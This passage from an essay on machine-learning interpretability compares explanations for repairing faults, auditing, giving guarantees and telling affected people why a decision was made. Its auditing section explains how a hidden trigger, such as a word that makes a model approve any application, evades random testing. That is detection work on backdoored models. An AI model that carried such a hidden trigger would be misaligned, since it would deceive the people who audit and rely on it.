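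One of his examples is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow. The explanation "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out nearly everything the network does, but it is enough for us to reject the network's reasoning. Another example is a tool that predicts reoffending using 137 variables. Researchers could reproduce its predictions from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

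*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends simplified explanations in science, provided that researchers acknowledge their limits and test what they imply, a position Oh calls "bounded factivity". In the paper's main example, Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreas tissue, then used attribution methods to see what the models relied on. The results led them to suspect that fat cells lay closer to the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin, in people with diabetes. They measured the distances and confirmed this after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

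The measurements support a claim about diabetes, but they don't show that the attributions were right about the models. A misleading explanation of a model can still suggest a true hypothesis about the pancreas. Oh makes this distinction and mainly defends using explanations to study the world. For a question about the network, the equivalent of measuring the tissue is intervening on the network. Oh acknowledges that he has no measurable criteria for when an explanation's limits are tight enough.

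Zerilli considers a harder case. An explanation says that a person's race led to a high risk score, but the model uses only criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. He thinks the explanation is somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It does reveal something about the model's effects, but it falsely implies that changing only the person's race would change the score. The false boundary in the yellow rule does no harm as long as nobody asks about images near it, but a lawyer would ask whether race itself changed the score, which this explanation gets wrong.

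### Four purposes compared

| Purpose | What-if questions that matter | Put first | What one can give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a fault | What would the model do if we changed this part or removed these training examples? Could the fault return by another route? What else would change? | Redesign utility | Brevity, and detail about unrelated parts |
| Auditing for a hidden rule | Would the answer change if only the suspected trigger changed? Would it change on inputs that nobody has tested? | Precision to find a rule, generality to rule one out | Detail about how the network carries out the rule |
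| Guaranteeing behaviour within limits | Could any permitted input make the model break the limit? Could errors in the explanation hide such a case? | Faithfulness in the worst case, across the permitted range | Ease of understanding, and everything outside the range |
| Telling an affected person why | Would the decision have been different if my record had been correct? What could I change to get a different decision? | Ease of understanding, among explanations that answer these questions correctly | The internal mechanism |

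Even Zerilli makes an exception for malfunctions, which may call for a deep understanding of the system. Buijsman notes that changing a network's internal parameters can have unintended effects because its parts interact so much. An engineer who wants to stop a loan model from using postcodes therefore needs to know which other decisions depend on the part she plans to remove. Her explanation can still leave out most of the network, and it need not apply to other models.

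An auditor looking for a hidden rule can tolerate many false leads if they are precise. She can test "The model approves any application that contains the word 'heron'" in a few minutes, so a tool that is wrong nine times out of ten could still be very useful. If the lead holds up, she has found the rule, even if she doesn't know which neurons implement it.

It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden rule. If a trigger occurs in one application in a million, a test on 10,000 random applications has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. To clear the model, she needs an explanation that covers inputs nobody has tried, which usually requires evidence about the network's internal workings. Without that evidence, she can report only that she found no hidden rule.

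When an explanation is meant to support a guarantee, a single bad case makes it inadequate, even if it is otherwise excellent. So far, compact proofs meet this standard only for very small models. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking, and called it unrealistic to expect interpretability to provide robust guarantees.

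An engineer can sometimes make a guarantee easier to establish by choosing a different architecture. One of Yao's examples is a neural additive model, which uses a separate small network for each input feature and adds up the results. If a lender's model has this form, a £1,000 pay rise changes the score by the same amount whatever the applicant's age or postcode. To guarantee that a pay rise never lowers anyone's score, the engineer needs to check only the network for income. However, the model cannot represent interactions between features, which may make its predictions worse.

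An affected person usually wants to challenge a decision or get a better one next time. Buijsman distinguishes objections to the data from objections to the reasoning. An applicant can correct a wrong income if she knows which data the lender used, but she needs to know the lender's reasoning to dispute it. A list of importance scores is unlikely to be enough, because in the user studies he reviews, such scores did not make people better at predicting a system's outputs.

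A short and faithful explanation can also leave her unable to judge the decision. In a case that Zerilli discusses, a system might find that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia. This is probably because doctors treat these patients more aggressively. If a hospital sent a patient home because asthma lowered her predicted risk, the explanation "because you have asthma" would be true but wouldn't reveal the mistake. To see it, she would also need to know how the hospital had treated earlier patients, so the explanation needs some of what Ylikoski and Kuorikoski call degree of integration.

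Buijsman suggests avoiding part of the problem by changing how organisations use AI. If a loan officer makes the decision for reasons she can state, and the network only helps with other work, such as finding missing documents, she can explain the decision without explaining the network. This works only if she actually decides for those reasons.

### Is redesign utility a separate virtue?

Redesign utility seems to be accuracy and precision in answering what-if questions about modified versions of a network. If two explanations were equally easy to use and answered every question about a network and its modified versions equally well, it is hard to see how one could have more redesign utility than the other.

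Predicting the effects of edits need not be a separate virtue from accuracy, precision and generality. The input rule for the alarm has those three virtues, but only for questions about inputs. It can't predict the effect of editing a hidden unit, so it isn't precise about that question.

Engineers also want help deciding which changes to try. A machine that correctly predicted the result of any proposed edit, but never suggested one, would let an engineer check a thousand repairs without showing her which to try first. An explanation that points to the friction in a joint or the snow in a photograph narrows her search. The same quality makes an explanation easy to reason with, and it helps auditors as much as engineers.

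So redesign utility is better understood as a choice of questions than as a separate virtue. The term is still useful, because researchers who test an explanation only on the original network may forget that a repair will change the network.

### When nobody knows the purpose yet

Researchers often study a network before anyone knows what the explanation will be for. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a fair point against funding only work with a planned application, but the examples are selected, since we remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. The DeepMind team's compromise is for researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, starting in a setting that is likely to be useful, and then check the results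 on a proxy task.

If the purpose is unknown, an explanation from which people can derive others is the safer choice. Someone who knows how Network 2 computes u, v and the output can work out the input rule, but can't work out u and v from the input rule alone. The more detailed explanation can therefore serve an engineer later, and a researcher can shorten it for a customer.

Researchers should give priority to explaining faithfully which internal quantities matter and how they depend on each other, because this is hard to rediscover. They don't need to provide a complete record of the network's calculations, since anyone with the network can already produce one. Such an explanation takes more work than a brief explanation of the outputs, and the effort is wasted if nobody ever asks about the inside of the network.

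Researchers can also make an explanation more useful to later readers by recording which inputs and interventions they tested and where the explanation failed. If they record that they tested the alarm only by opening doors and windows, an engineer who later wants to remove a hidden unit will know to run new tests first.
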